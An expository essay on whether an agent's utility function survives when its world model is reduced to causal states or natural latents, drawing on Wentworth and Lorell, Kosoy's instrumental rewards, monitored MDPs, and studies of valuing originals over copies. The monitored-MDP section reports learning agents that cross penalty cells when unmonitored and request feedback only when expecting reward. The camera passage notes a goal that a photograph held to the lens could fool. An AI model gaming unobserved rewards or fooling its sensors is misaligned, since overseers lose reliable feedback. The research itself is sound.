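You can see this in a table with a row for each value of X₁ and a column for each value of X₂. The possible pairs must form separate blocks that share no row or column, and X₁ and X₂ must be independent within each block. The natural latent is the label of the block. The three dictionaries give three blocks.

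Even a small overlap eliminates an exact natural latent. If the dictionaries were English and French, the word "table" could come from either, so the two blocks would join. The language would still be an approximate natural latent. If 2% of draws from each dictionary were shared words, equally likely in both, seeing one word would leave an average of 0.02 bits of uncertainty about the language.

In an earlier post, Wentworth and Lorell point out the importance of zero probabilities. If every pair of values is possible, then f₁ and f₂ must agree on every pair, so both are constant. The constant is a natural latent only if X₁ and X₂ are independent. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are single flips of the same coin of unknown bias, they are dependent because heads on one makes heads on the other more likely. But one flip is far too little data to estimate the bias, so no good natural latent exists.

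More data helps only if each observable contains enough of it. For 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls and the last 500 as two observables, because their error bound grows with the number of observables. In the same post, they warn against replacing the bias with the exact frequencies of the 1,000 rolls. If you know those frequencies and 999 of the rolls, you can work out the remaining roll by subtraction. Knowing the final digits of the frequencies therefore makes the rolls dependent on each other, although they are independent given the bias.

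### Between the past and the future

Let X₁ be the whole past of a stationary sequence and X₂ its whole future. Wentworth and Lorell's paper does not discuss causal states, but their theorem and the minimality of causal states together link these states to natural latents. The derivation below is not taken from either literature.

The causal states described earlier are forward ones. Running the sequence backwards gives reverse causal states, which group futures that give the same probabilities for the past. The forward state is a function of the past, and the reverse state is a function of the future. Both mediate between the past and the future, which are independent given either state.

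Suppose an exact natural latent Λ exists. Both causal states are mediators, so each determines Λ. Λ is also a function of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does, so it is a sufficient statistic. The forward causal state is a function of every sufficient statistic, so Λ determines it. The same argument with past and future swapped shows that Λ determines the reverse causal state. All three variables therefore carry the same information.

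Conversely, if the forward and reverse causal states determine each other, you can recover the forward state from the future as well as from the past. The forward state is then redundant as well as a mediator, so it is a natural latent. Therefore, an exact natural latent between past and future exists if and only if the forward and reverse causal states determine each other, and in that case it is the causal state up to relabeling.

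The Even process, in which ones come in blocks of even length, meets this condition, but the golden mean process does not. In the golden mean process, a 1 always follows a 0, and a fair coin decides the symbol after each 1.

| | Even process | Golden mean process |
|---|---|---|
| Forward causal state | parity of the ones since the last zero | the last symbol |
| Reverse causal state | parity of the ones before the next zero | the next symbol |
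| Entropy of the forward causal state | 0.918 bits | 0.918 bits |
| Uncertainty about it given the future | 0 bits | 0.667 bits |

In the Even process, a block that has already produced an odd number of ones must produce an odd number more, so the two parities always match.

In the golden mean process, the last symbol is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3. If the next symbol is 0, the last one must have been 1. If the next symbol is 1, which happens with probability 2/3, the last one is equally likely to have been 0 or 1. Later symbols don't help, because the next symbol screens them off from the past. The future therefore leaves (2/3) × 1 ≈ 0.667 bits of uncertainty about the causal state.

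Suppose Alice's latent is the last symbol of the past in a golden mean process, and Bob's is the first symbol of the future. Both latents mediate between past and future, but when Bob's is 1, Alice's is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If Alice prefers one value of her latent to the other, Bob cannot tell from his own latent in that case whether hers has the value she prefers. He could still find out by looking at the last symbol of the past.

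Even when approximation is allowed, the causal state is a worse natural latent here than a constant. Its total error is 0.667 bits, all of it from recovering the state from the future. A constant, which contains no information, has a total error of only 0.252 bits, the amount of information that the past and future share.

The derivation also implies that generators with less entropy than the ε-machine, such as Löhr's, can exist only for processes with no exact natural latent. The current state of a hidden Markov model mediates between past and future, so if an exact natural latent exists, the state must determine it. The state must then have at least as much entropy as the causal state.

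### Tiny mixtures

All of these results assume that Alice and Bob agree exactly about the observables. That is a strong assumption, since an agent usually changes its model because the new one predicts better. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell tried to replace exact agreement with a small KL divergence and found a counterexample.

A channel takes in a one-million-bit message, X₁, and outputs one million bits, X₂. It either copies the message perfectly or is broken and outputs unrelated random bits. Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel working, and Bob assigns the same probability to it being broken. The divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with the two million bits of data.

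In Alice's model, the two ends of the channel share only about a billionth of a bit on average, so a constant, which contains no information, is an excellent approximate natural latent. In Bob's model, the message itself, which contains a million bits, is an approximate natural latent with about the same error. With longer messages and smaller mixing probabilities, the errors can be as small as you like while the gap between the latents grows exponentially with the divergence. A small divergence alone therefore can't guarantee that the latents match.

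The counterexample depends partly on the choice of measure. Alice and Bob make opposite predictions with near certainty, and few people would call their beliefs almost identical. Wentworth and Lorell concede this, but they are reluctant to drop the KL divergence because it fits the methods from information theory and thermodynamics that they want to use.

But fifty bits is very little evidence. Suppose Alice watches the channel one bit at a time. Her odds on a working channel start at 2⁻⁵⁰ to 1 and double with each matching bit. After 100 matching bits they are 2⁵⁰ to 1, and her beliefs about the rest of the message are the same as Bob's were at the start. Alice has only updated on data in accordance with her model, and her natural latent has gone from nothing to almost a million bits. If she had restated her utility function in terms of the earlier latent, the restated function could not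 have expressed any preference about the message.

Another remedy is to use a particular natural latent that changes less. For each distribution, Wentworth and Lorell build a latent by resampling, replacing each observable with a fresh draw based on the other. The result is almost always random noise in Alice's model, with a tiny chance of containing part of the real data, while in Bob's it almost always contains the message. The latent's information content still differs between the models by about a million bits, but what a given value implies about the channel differs by only about 100 bits on average. In July 2024 they added a bound for the general case, which they call mediocre and which grows with the number of variables.

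They also consider dropping the two distributions. Both agents would then look for latents that are approximately natural under a single true distribution of the environment, although neither can observe that distribution directly.

Some readers questioned whether the instability is a fault, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how researchers divide up the brain, though it contains far fewer bits than the brain. One commenter added that people who hold two incompatible theories usually keep a set of concepts for each and weigh the theories against each other. On that view, Alice should keep both latents, along with the probability that each applies. This seems a sensible way to preserve a utility function, but it only works if she thought of the second theory in advance, which an agent in an ontological crisis typically has not done.

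### Stochastic and deterministic latents

Many plausible latents are not redundant in the sense used so far. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gives the example of a bathroom in which the temperature affects both the mirror and your skin. The mirror fogs above a certain temperature, and your goosebumps disappear at about the same temperature. Neither shows the exact temperature, but once you have looked at the mirror, your skin adds almost no information about it.

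The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent. It mediates between the observables, and once either observable is known, the other adds little information about the temperature, so I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) are small. A deterministic natural latent is stricter, because each observable must nearly determine its value. In the bathroom example, that latent is whether the air is warm enough for the mirror to fog.

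Stochastic latents are unique in a weaker sense. For 1,000 flips of a biased coin, Wentworth and Lorell note that the bias is one such latent and the bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu on a given day in 2033 is another. Both carry the same information about the flips, but a utility function might well depend on the rainfall. Their March 2025 draft used stochastic latents, which guaranteed only that Alice's latent was a random function of Bob's. The September version switched to deterministic latents, which guaranteed that it was an ordinary function.

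The switch would lose little if every good stochastic latent came with a deterministic one that is nearly as good. This is true when the errors are zero, since the observables then form blocks and the block label is deterministic. In August 2025 the pair announced a proof for the approximate case, with the deterministic latent's errors at most about nine times the stochastic one's. The proof began by redrawing the latent from its distribution given one observable alone. This makes one redundancy condition exact, and an earlier theorem on resampling was supposed to keep the other errors small.

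That theorem was wrong. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen describe spending about 20 hours working through the proof before they found the flaw. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples to show that redrawing the latent can multiply the error without limit. The translation theorem did not depend on the failed proof, but that proof had been the reason for thinking that the stricter definition covered as many cases as the looser one.

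Harwood and Gillen still believed the conjecture. They searched numerically for the best deterministic and stochastic latents and compared their total errors. For observables with two values, the deterministic error was never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic error, and for observables with three values, the largest reliable ratios were around 1.79.

They also looked for a proof based on simple deterministic latents. A constant has an error of I(X₁; X₂), and a copy of one observable has an error equal to the uncertainty that the other leaves about it. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* adds that any function of the two observables has redundancy errors of at most H(X₂ | X₁) and H(X₁ | X₂). A reader showed that constants and copies are not enough, using the example of two strings of 2k random bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise unrelated. The shared bits are an exact natural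 latent, while a constant and a copy each have an error of k bits.

In August 2026 Lorell published a proof for observables with finitely many values. He developed it with the help of language models and checked it in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. The proof shows that some deterministic latent has total error at most C times that of any stochastic latent, with the same constant C for every distribution. The first version gave C = 1771. Later versions lowered it to 698 and then to 96, and other work extended the result to more than two observables. The smallest possible C is probably close to 2. One researcher who had formalised the conjecture independently confirmed that the proof also settles that version. The proof is too complicated to give much insight into why the result holds, and it does not re-establish the old theorem about resampling.

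In the example of Carol's coin, the bias mediates exactly, but a second batch of flips adds about half a bit of information about it, however large the batches are, because doubling the data halves the variance of the estimate. The bias's two redundancy errors therefore total about one bit. With C = 96, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits, but a constant latent already achieves 3.9 bits. If C could be reduced to 2, the guarantee would be 2 bits, which would rule out the constant latent but still allow a large error for a latent meant to carry a utility function.

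## Testing whether a utility function survives the reduction

Causal states and natural latents both sort situations into classes. A situation here is everything the old world model specifies: what the agent has seen and done so far, and the values of the latent variables. Let r(x) be the class of situation x. To carry a utility function U over, you need a function u on the classes such that U(x) = u(r(x)) for every x. Such a function exists if and only if U is constant on every class:

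- If U(x) = u(r(x)) for every x, then any two situations in a class c have the same utility, u(c).
- If U is constant on every class, let u(c) be the value that U takes on c. Then U(x) = u(r(x)) for every x.

Multiplying all utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves preferences unchanged, but never makes two unequal utilities equal. A function that fails the test therefore still fails after either change.

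A distinction between situations is predictively idle if it doesn't change the probabilities of the prediction target. Minimal predictive states merge situations that differ only in predictively idle ways, so U survives only if it assigns the same utility to all the situations that are merged together. The uniqueness theorems are irrelevant to whether U does this, because they concern only r.

### The best substitute

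When U fails the test, a designer might settle for an approximation. Suppose the designer must give each class a single number v and wants the smallest average squared error. For a class c,

E[(U − v)² | c] = Var(U | c) + (E[U | c] − v)².

Only the second term depends on v, and it is zero when v is the average utility of the class. The expected loss is then E[Var(U | r)], the variance of utility within each class, averaged over the classes.

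In the Even process, where ones come in blocks of even length, suppose the agent's utility is the number of ones since the last zero. The causal state gives only the parity of that number. Within each state, each extra pair of ones halves the probability, so the count averages 2 in the Even state and 3 in the Odd state, with a variance of 8 in both. The causal state therefore explains less than 3% of the utility's total variance of 8.22, even though it predicts the sequence as well as the whole past does.

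Part of the loss may be ignorance that the agent would have without any reduction. For a reduction of the past, the loss splits in two:

E[Var(U | r)] = E[Var(U | past)] + E[Var(E[U | past] | r)].

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even if the agent remembers everything, and the second is the uncertainty added by merging pasts. Suppose the coin in the sealed box has utility 1 for heads and 0 for tails, it started heads up with probability 0.9, and the agent is equally likely to have turned the box an odd or an even number of times. An agent that remembers its turns gives heads a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. The box's single causal state gives only the average, 0.5. The loss is 0.25, of which 0.09 comes from not knowing the starting position and 0.16 from forgetting the turns.

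### An occupant nobody can see

An error in the utilities matters mainly if it changes what the agent does. Suppose a sealed room has an occupant whom the agent will never observe. The agent can press a button once, which raises the occupant's welfare from 0 to 10. Pressing does not affect anything the agent could observe afterwards. The agent loses 1 unit of utility when it presses and gains utility equal to the occupant's welfare in the state that follows.

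The probability of each future is the same with or without the press in the past, so the two pasts belong to the same causal state. Any function on causal states therefore assigns both pasts the same value v.

| Utility function | Press | Do nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 | press |
| Restated on causal states | v − 1 | v | do nothing |

The choice is the same for every v, so averaging doesn't help. The agent does nothing and forgoes a net gain of 9.

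The loss can be zero despite this failure. If the agent presses with probability p, the average welfare in the class is 10p and the expected squared error is 100p(1 − p). The error is 25 when p is one half, but it is zero when the agent never presses. A substitute can therefore match the true utility with probability 1 while giving the agent no reason to press. Because the class average also depends on how often the agent presses, two agents with the same utility function and the same classes could get different substitutes. A canonical target was meant to remove this kind of ambiguity.

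A designer could credit the 10 to the act of pressing instead of to the state that follows. This works in the sealed room, but not when the benefit depends on several acts. If the occupant needs two doses of a medicine and the first leaves no observable trace, the second dose is worth 10 if the occupant took the first and nothing otherwise, but the causal state merges those two histories.

Some failures of the constancy test are harmless. If an agent cares how a battle ended centuries ago and no trace of the outcome remains, its utility varies within a class. But nothing the agent does now can change the outcome, and the outcome adds the same amount to the utility of every option.

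### Where the value goes missing

The button press shows how information can be lost when its traces vanish. The agent observed the press, so a complete memory would preserve it, but a minimal predictor drops it because remembering it improves no forecast. If the agent kept a log that it could read later, the press would affect future observations, and the causal states would distinguish the two pasts.

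Memory doesn't help when a hidden variable never affects the observables. No log of the agent's observations and turns could reveal which face of the coin was up when someone sealed the box.

A third kind of loss affects facts that are observed directly but recorded in only one place. Suppose a house has two cameras. Both show whether the hall light is on (S). The kitchen camera also shows whether the stove is on (A), and the garden camera also shows whether the gate is open (B). The three facts are independent, and the two observables are X₁ = (S, A) and X₂ = (S, B).

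S is the natural latent because each camera reveals it (redundancy) and the two pictures are independent given S (mediation). Natural latents are unique up to relabelling, so no other natural latent could include the stove. If the agent's utility is 1 when the stove is off and 0 when it is on, and the stove is off half the time, the best approximation to the utility using only S is 0.5 everywhere. The loss is 0.25, the same as with no cameras.

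This loss depends on how the agents divide the world into observables. If the observables are instead two pictures from the kitchen camera taken a minute apart, the stove will nearly always look the same in both, and its state can be part of an approximate natural latent. Alice and Bob could also state the goal in terms of the kitchen camera's picture, since they share it. But an agent could satisfy that goal by holding a photograph of a cold stove in front of the lens, so the goal would have the same weakness as a reward channel.

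Gács and Körner studied this example's structure in the 1970s, long before natural latents were introduced. They asked how many bits two people can extract separately from X₁ and X₂ so that both end up with the same bits. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) restates their result that the number is zero unless the table of possible pairs splits into blocks. The number equals the mutual information only if the variables are independent within each block, which is the condition for an exact natural latent. The theorem holds even if the two people have long runs of independent copies of X₁ and X₂ and tolerate a small error per copy, so repetition does not turn the stove into shared information.

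In *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives*, Wang, Ishwar and Rane (2014) use the block's label, which they call the common part, to determine what two parties can compute without revealing their private data to each other. One of their tests merges all values of X₁ that give the same probabilities for X₂, and all values of X₂ that give the same probabilities for X₁. An exact natural latent exists if and only if each merged variable determines the other, which is the condition derived earlier for forward and reverse causal states.

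In the house example, this merging already removes the stove, because S is the minimal sufficient statistic of the kitchen picture for predicting the garden picture. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) proves that replacing variables with sufficient statistics leaves their common information unchanged. So loosening the redundancy condition would not bring the stove back if the target is still only what one camera's picture predicts about the other's.

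### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

A designer could start from utility functions that survive the reduction by construction, instead of choosing one and testing whether it survives. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) takes this approach. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and it normally perceives the reward after every action. Kosoy asks which rewards an agent can learn to pursue without perceiving them.

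Some such rewards are not learnable, even when the agent can make no irreversible mistakes. In Kosoy's example, an environment starts in a state worth 1/2 and then moves between a good state worth 1 and a bad state worth 0. The agent has two actions and always sees the same observation. Under one hypothesis, the first action leads to the good state and the second to the bad one. Under the other, the effects are reversed. The two hypotheses have opposite best policies, and the agent cannot learn which hypothesis is true because its observation never changes.

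One response is to replace the reward with its expected value given the agent's history. Unlike the class average in the sealed room, this expectation depends on the full record of actions, so it preserves every policy's expected utility. But it changes the agent's regret, which is how much less the agent earns on average than a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start. Suppose both hypotheses are equally likely and each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The agent's expected total is 5 and the reference agent's is 9.5, so the regret is 4.5. With the averaged reward, every state appears to be worth 1/2, so the reference agent's total is also 5 and the calculated regret is zero.

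Kosoy traces the problem to rewards on states that are only labels in a model, and assigns rewards to *instrumental states* instead. An instrumental state that covers n steps gives, for each action, the probability of each observation and the instrumental state for the remaining n − 1 steps. The full version covers an unlimited future. Two instrumental states are identical if they give the same probabilities for what the agent would observe under every policy. If the environment's probabilities are known, the histories that lead to the same instrumental state form a causal state of the kind that treats actions as inputs.

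Kosoy defines an instrumental reward function in two ways:

- It is a continuous, affine function of the instrumental state. Affine means that a mixture of states gets the average of their rewards, weighted by their probabilities.
- It is the expected score of an experiment. The agent follows a policy that is certain to stop eventually, and then computes a bounded score from what it did and saw.

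The first definition excludes some reward functions that depend only on the instrumental state. Suppose a machine has two buttons and the agent may press only one of them, once. An instrumental state is then a pair of probabilities that a lamp lights, one for each button. If a fair coin flip determines whether both buttons work or neither does, the lamp lights with probability 1/2 whichever button the agent presses. The same is true if the flip determines whether only the left or only the right button works. The agent cannot distinguish these two lotteries by pressing a button, so an instrumental reward function must assign them the same value. A reward of 1 when the buttons match and 0 when they differ assigns the lotteries values of 1 and 0, so it is not instrumental, even though each of the four possible machines is a different instrumental state.

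Kosoy proves that the two definitions are equivalent. Every experiment gives a function that is affine, because the expected score of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected scores, and continuous, because very long runs are too rare to make it discontinuous. In the other direction, Kosoy approximates the reward function by functions of the next few steps, adding a smaller correction each time the horizon grows. An experiment can estimate each correction, and the agent chooses at random which of these experiments to run. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, scores between −2 and 2 are enough. The score is an unbiased estimate of the reward for the state in which the experiment began, though a single run may be far off.

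The table applies this criterion to several of Kosoy's examples, along with the coin and the occupant.

| Valued fact | Experiment | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A donor's gift protects distant strangers from malaria | measure their health | yes |
| Paperclips lie intact in a box with a closed shutter | open the shutter, which ruins them | yes |
| Gold and silver balls are in the right bins for their weight | test which metal is heavier | yes |
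| A being that never affects the world is content | none | no |
| The coin in the sealed box shows heads | none | no |
| The occupant of the sealed room is well after the press | none | no |
| A client survives after the bodyguard robot is destroyed | none that the robot can run | no |

Most of the time, the paperclip agent doesn't see what it values, because the best policy keeps the shutter closed. The criterion requires only that an experiment be possible, not that the agent run it or that the valued thing survive it.

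Excluding the bodyguard is more troubling, since its designers may want it to sacrifice itself. If the robot receives the same blank observation forever after it is destroyed, destruction is a single instrumental state with the same reward whether or not the client lives. Kosoy considers modelling the robot as a ghost that keeps watching but can no longer act, and calls this fragile. Another option is to allow arbitrary rewards for states after death, but this loses the guarantee of learning. Kosoy hopes to restore the guarantee with an adviser who already knows when sacrifice is worthwhile, but leaves the details to future work.

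A broader class, *semi-instrumental* reward functions, may also depend on the agent's remembered history. The occupant's welfare qualifies, because the history records whether the agent pressed the button. If the agent forgets, it may never be able to estimate the reward again. Kosoy still sees a reason to study the narrower class. Every policy is optimal for some semi-instrumental reward function, so the fact that an agent's behaviour is optimal for one is little evidence about whether it pursues a goal.

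Kosoy's learning guarantee covers the case in which the agent sees the environment's state but doesn't know what it means, like a robot that can tell gold from silver but not which is heavier. The agent draws a model at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that model for a while, runs a reward experiment, and repeats. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, so that the agent gives more weight to the distant future, its regret per step is at most about

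C [(τ + t)(D₁ + 1)(D₂ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))]<sup>1/3</sup>.

Here C is a constant, t is the longest expected duration of the experiment, τ measures how much a bad starting state can reduce long-run reward, and D₁ and D₂ measure the variety of possible reward functions. The regret shrinks to zero slowly. Ignoring the logarithm, a thousandfold reduction in 1 − γ reduces the bound tenfold, while the corresponding bound for perceived rewards falls about thirtyfold because it has a square root. The guarantee requires τ to be finite, so it does not apply if there are traps such as the robot's destruction.

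An instrumental reward function applies to any world model with the same actions and observations, because each state of the model corresponds to an instrumental state. This avoids de Blanc's problem of mapping new states to old ones. But a designer who starts with a utility function on one model must still extend it to instrumental states that the old model never produces. Kosoy suggests choosing the simplest extension but does not develop the idea. Kosoy also doubts that de Blanc's method would give an affine function. Passing the constancy test in the old model therefore does not determine the values of situations that only the new model can describe.

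### Rewards that a monitor sometimes hides

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) studies a more practical version of the problem. For example, a household robot gets feedback from its owner, who is often out. If it spills water while the owner is away, nobody reacts, but the spill is just as undesirable. In the paper's framework, the environment produces a reward after every action, and a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees it. The agent may be able to influence the monitor, for example by asking for feedback in exchange for a penalty. The agent's goal is to maximise the sum of all rewards, including those it doesn't see.

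The robot can see what state the environment is in, but it may not know what that state is worth. This is almost the reverse of the problem in the sealed room, where the agent outside knows what each outcome is worth but the causal state no longer distinguishes those outcomes.

Parisi and colleagues compared learning algorithms on a grid of nine cells. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, seeing the reward for a step carried a penalty of 0.2, and in two of the three versions some cells had a penalty of 10. An agent that treated hidden rewards as zero walked across the penalty cells unmonitored and asked for feedback only when it expected a positive reward. An agent that ignored steps with hidden rewards learned to ask for monitoring all the time. The agent that learned the best policy in all three versions kept an average of the rewards it had seen for each environment state and action,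 and used that average whenever the monitor hid the reward. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a similar case in which the best policy reaches the goal with monitoring off, because the agent still receives the reward it doesn't observe.

The averaging method provably converges to an optimal policy in finite environments if the agent can keep returning to every state, can see every reward in some state of the monitor, and never receives a false reward. Under these conditions, asking for monitoring is a simple experiment in Kosoy's sense.

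If some rewards are never visible, an agent may be unable to find the best policy however much it explores. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that assumes the lowest possible value for any reward the agent still hasn't seen after sufficient attempts. In the paper's example, one path leads to a snake, another to gold, and a third to either a snake or a more valuable treasure that the agent can never see. The agent takes the gold. Pessimism could also discourage it from looking for rewards that are merely hard to observe, so a second part of the algorithm makes it explore those first. Kazemipour and colleagues prove that the amount of experience the algorithm needs grows only polynomially, but the guarantee is for the policy that is best under the worst-case assumption about unseen rewards. If the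 reward for pressing the button in the sealed room were never visible, this agent would assume the worst about pressing and leave the occupant at 0.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, instead train a neural network to predict hidden rewards from visible ones. Their simulated robot waters plants in a setting with more than 10¹⁸ states, too many for a table of averages. With this network, agents behaved near-optimally in some environments where the formal definition makes the best policy impossible to learn, because the unmonitored situations resembled the monitored ones. The network also extended rewards to situations where they did not apply, which led to undesirable behaviour. To limit this, they sample several reward models and train the agent on the average of the worst few. A similar network might learn from cases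 where people are visible that helping is good, and so press the button for the occupant. If it were wrong about the occupant, no later observation would correct it.

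## What people value that leaves no trace

The sealed room is a problem for real goals only if people want things they will never observe, and many seem to. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth gives the example that he may want someone who went missing ten years ago to live out a happy life, though he may never find out whether they did. If nothing he will ever see depends on the answer, a minimal predictor of his observations puts a happy life and a miserable one in the same class. Yet the missing person knows the answer, and a good detective might find it.

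### Idle for whom

Suppose two situations differ in a single fact. The fact can be predictively idle in three senses, each stricter than the one before:

- *Idle for one observer.* The fact doesn't change the probability of anything that this observer will see from now on, whatever she does.
- *Idle for every possible observer.* The same holds for anyone, wherever they stand and whatever instruments they use.
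- *Idle in the complete physical description.* The two situations agree on every physical fact, past, present and future.

The words "from now on" mean that even a fact somebody once witnessed can become idle, as the button press in the sealed room did.

| Fact | Idle for the person who cares | Idle for every possible observer | Idle in the complete physical description |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing friend is happy | yes | no | no |
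| Your experiences come from a machine | yes, once you are inside | no | no |
| This teddy bear is the original and not its perfect copy, after an unrecorded shuffle | yes | yes | no |
| A hermit spoke certain words, alone, in the year 1200 | yes | almost certainly | no |
| Two electrons have exchanged places | yes | yes | yes |

The two bears have travelled different paths through space, so a full physical history distinguishes them even if no examination could. The hermit's words set the air moving, but no instrument could now reconstruct them from the motions of the molecules. In quantum mechanics, by contrast, exchanging two electrons gives the same physical state, and few people, if any, seem to mind the exchange.

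Most everyday examples resemble the case of the missing friend. The fact is idle for the person who cares about it, but someone else could check it, so a statistic that also had to predict other people's observations would keep it. Conscious experience is the most serious candidate for a valued fact that is idle in the complete physical description.

### The stranger and the promise

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger whose disease people believe is fatal. Parfit feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. Much later, when Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger is cured. Parfit finds it implausible that the cure makes his own life better, and he uses the case to argue against the theory that your life goes better whenever any of your desires is fulfilled.

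Parfit's verdict is about well-being, which is how good a life is for the person living it, whereas a utility function represents preferences. Parfit wanted the stranger to recover, and would presumably have paid a small sum to bring the recovery about. His utility function must therefore rank the stranger's recovery above the stranger's death, even if neither outcome affects his own well-being.

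Some philosophers hold a mental state theory of well-being, on which only a person's own experiences can make her life better or worse. The best-known version is hedonism, which counts only pleasure and pain. A hedonist can still leave her savings to a hospital that will open after her death. A defender of causal states who argues that well-being depends only on experience would therefore also have to show that people care only about their own well-being. A hedonist who cares about everyone's pleasure has a utility function that depends on experiences all over the world, nearly all of which are idle for her.

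A promise to a dying person raises a similar difficulty about the past. Suppose a woman, alone with her dying father, promises to sell his house only to a family with children. A developer later offers more. Whichever buyer she picks, the promise does not change the probabilities of her later observations, apart from her memory of making it. A minimal predictor that treats actions as inputs and does not count recollections as observations therefore assigns the same state whether or not she promised. No utility function on its states can make her reason to refuse the developer depend on the promise. Counting her memories as observations would keep the promise in the model, but only for as long as she remembers it. She may well think that she would still be bound by the promise if a pill made her forget it.

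Her preference for keeping the promise plausibly began as a habit. People who break promises tend to be found out and lose friends, so people learn to keep their word and go on doing so even when nobody could find out. The preference still belongs in her utility function unless she would stop caring once she saw that this particular promise had no consequences. Some people would stop caring, but others would still turn the developer down, and a translation of their goals has to preserve the promise, wherever their attitude came from.

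### People one will never meet

Wentworth's ideal agent can value the happiness of people it doesn't know exist, because it only has to know how its utility changes with the things its actions influence. It never has to calculate its total utility. If its choices never affect certain people, its behaviour cannot reveal how much it cares about them.

Losing such a value in translation is as harmless as losing the outcome of the ancient battle. The danger arises when a person can affect an outcome but will not learn of it, as when a donor leaves money in a will. Actual gifts are ambiguous evidence, since donors also enjoy giving. A cleaner test would separate the outcome from the feeling. Suppose a father's daughter has disappeared. He can either have money sent to her or order a forged letter in which she says she is well, and he will forget his choice either way. If he sends the money, he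 values an outcome he will never learn of more than the daily comfort of believing she is well.

Nobody can run that test on real fathers, so the evidence comes from staged tricks and imagined scenarios.

### Copies of loved objects

Hood and Bloom (2008), in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, offered children a choice between an object and a copy that seemed identical. The University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* describes a scientific-looking copying machine that was really a conjurer's cabinet, with an accomplice behind a screen who slipped in the replicas. According to a summary by the journalist Jonah Lehrer, reproduced in Glenn's *Significant Objects Meme (18)* (2010), 43 children aged three to six took part, and they chose the duplicate of an ordinary toy 62% of the time.

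The blanket or soft toy that a child slept with was another matter. Women's Health Today's *The Comfort of Childhood Toys and Attachment* (2017) reports that four of the strongly attached children refused to let the machine copy it, and that 13 of the other 18 rejected the copy. That makes 17 of 22, or 77%, who stayed with the original. (The University of Bristol puts the refusals at a quarter of the children, which is more than four in 22.)

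These children may simply have doubted that the copy was perfect. The copy of the blanket offered no advantage, so even a slight doubt would be a reason to keep the original. A small flaw in the copy of an ordinary toy would hardly matter.

Hood and Bloom's second study partly answers this objection. Six-year-olds saw a metal goblet copied. When told it was special because it was made of silver, they valued the copy as much as the original, but when told it had once belonged to the Queen, they valued the original more. A general distrust of the machine would have lowered the value they gave the silver copy too.

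The children could still have believed the machine copies metal but leaves out something else. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom showed five- and six-year-olds a live hamster that a machine had apparently duplicated. These children thought the duplicate had more of the hamster's physical properties than of its memories. A child who thinks similarly about a royal goblet does not regard the copy as perfect, so her preference is not yet evidence that she values a distinction she considers idle.

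Adults show a similar preference. Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014), in *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, asked 241 people in the United States and India to imagine that physicists had built a machine that makes exact copies. Each person rated one object and its copy. Each rating averaged three answers: the object's price as a percentage of the original's market value, how much the person would like to own it, and whether it belongs in a museum.

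| Object | US, original | US, copy | India, original | India, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting by a famous artist | 76 | 39 | 70 | 57 |
| President Kennedy's sweater | 79 | 29 | 60 | 49 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 73 | 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 76 | 44 |

Every gap is statistically significant except the Indian one for the sweater. In a follow-up with 609 people, the sweater belonged to each person's favourite living celebrity, and Indian respondents also valued the original more. In both studies, the gaps for the painting and the sweater were larger among Americans, while the two groups barely differed on the bone and the rock. Gjersoe and colleagues attribute the larger American gaps to the greater weight that American culture places on individuals.

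These ratings are weaker evidence of personal preference than they seem. The follow-up questions were only about money, and an original sells for more than a copy because other people want it, so a person with no interest in an object's history could give the same answers. Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy* describes how the graffiti artist Banksy had a street vendor in New York sell original canvases without saying whose they were. The first two sold for $30 each, though each was worth at least $150,000 on the art market. Once buyers know who painted a canvas, its history predicts its price, so the history matters even to a dealer who cares only about profit.

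Why people prefer originals also affects whether the preference could survive a change of world model. In *Art and authenticity*, Newman and Bloom (2012) ran five experiments in which adults read about an original object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and its duplicate. They examined two explanations. One is that people value a painting as the product of a unique creative performance. The other, which psychologists call contagion, is that people think the artist's touch has given the object a special quality. According to a report on the experiments in The Psychologist, both play a part.

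If the contagion explanation is right, the preference depends on a latent variable that probably has no referent, like the happiness of ghosts. Pacific Standard's *Why Original Artworks Move Us More Than Reproductions* reports a later study in which people were more likely to deny that a duplicate was the same painting if the artist had painted the original himself. Some said this was because he had poured his soul into it. An owner who gave up that belief might stop caring which canvas she had. The performance explanation needs no such belief, because the artist did paint one canvas and not the other. A person can still value that fact after learning all of physics. Other explanations are also possible, since *The Mind in the Object* reports studies of symbolic objects in which uniqueness, scarcity, touch and creative performance together did not account for how people valued them.

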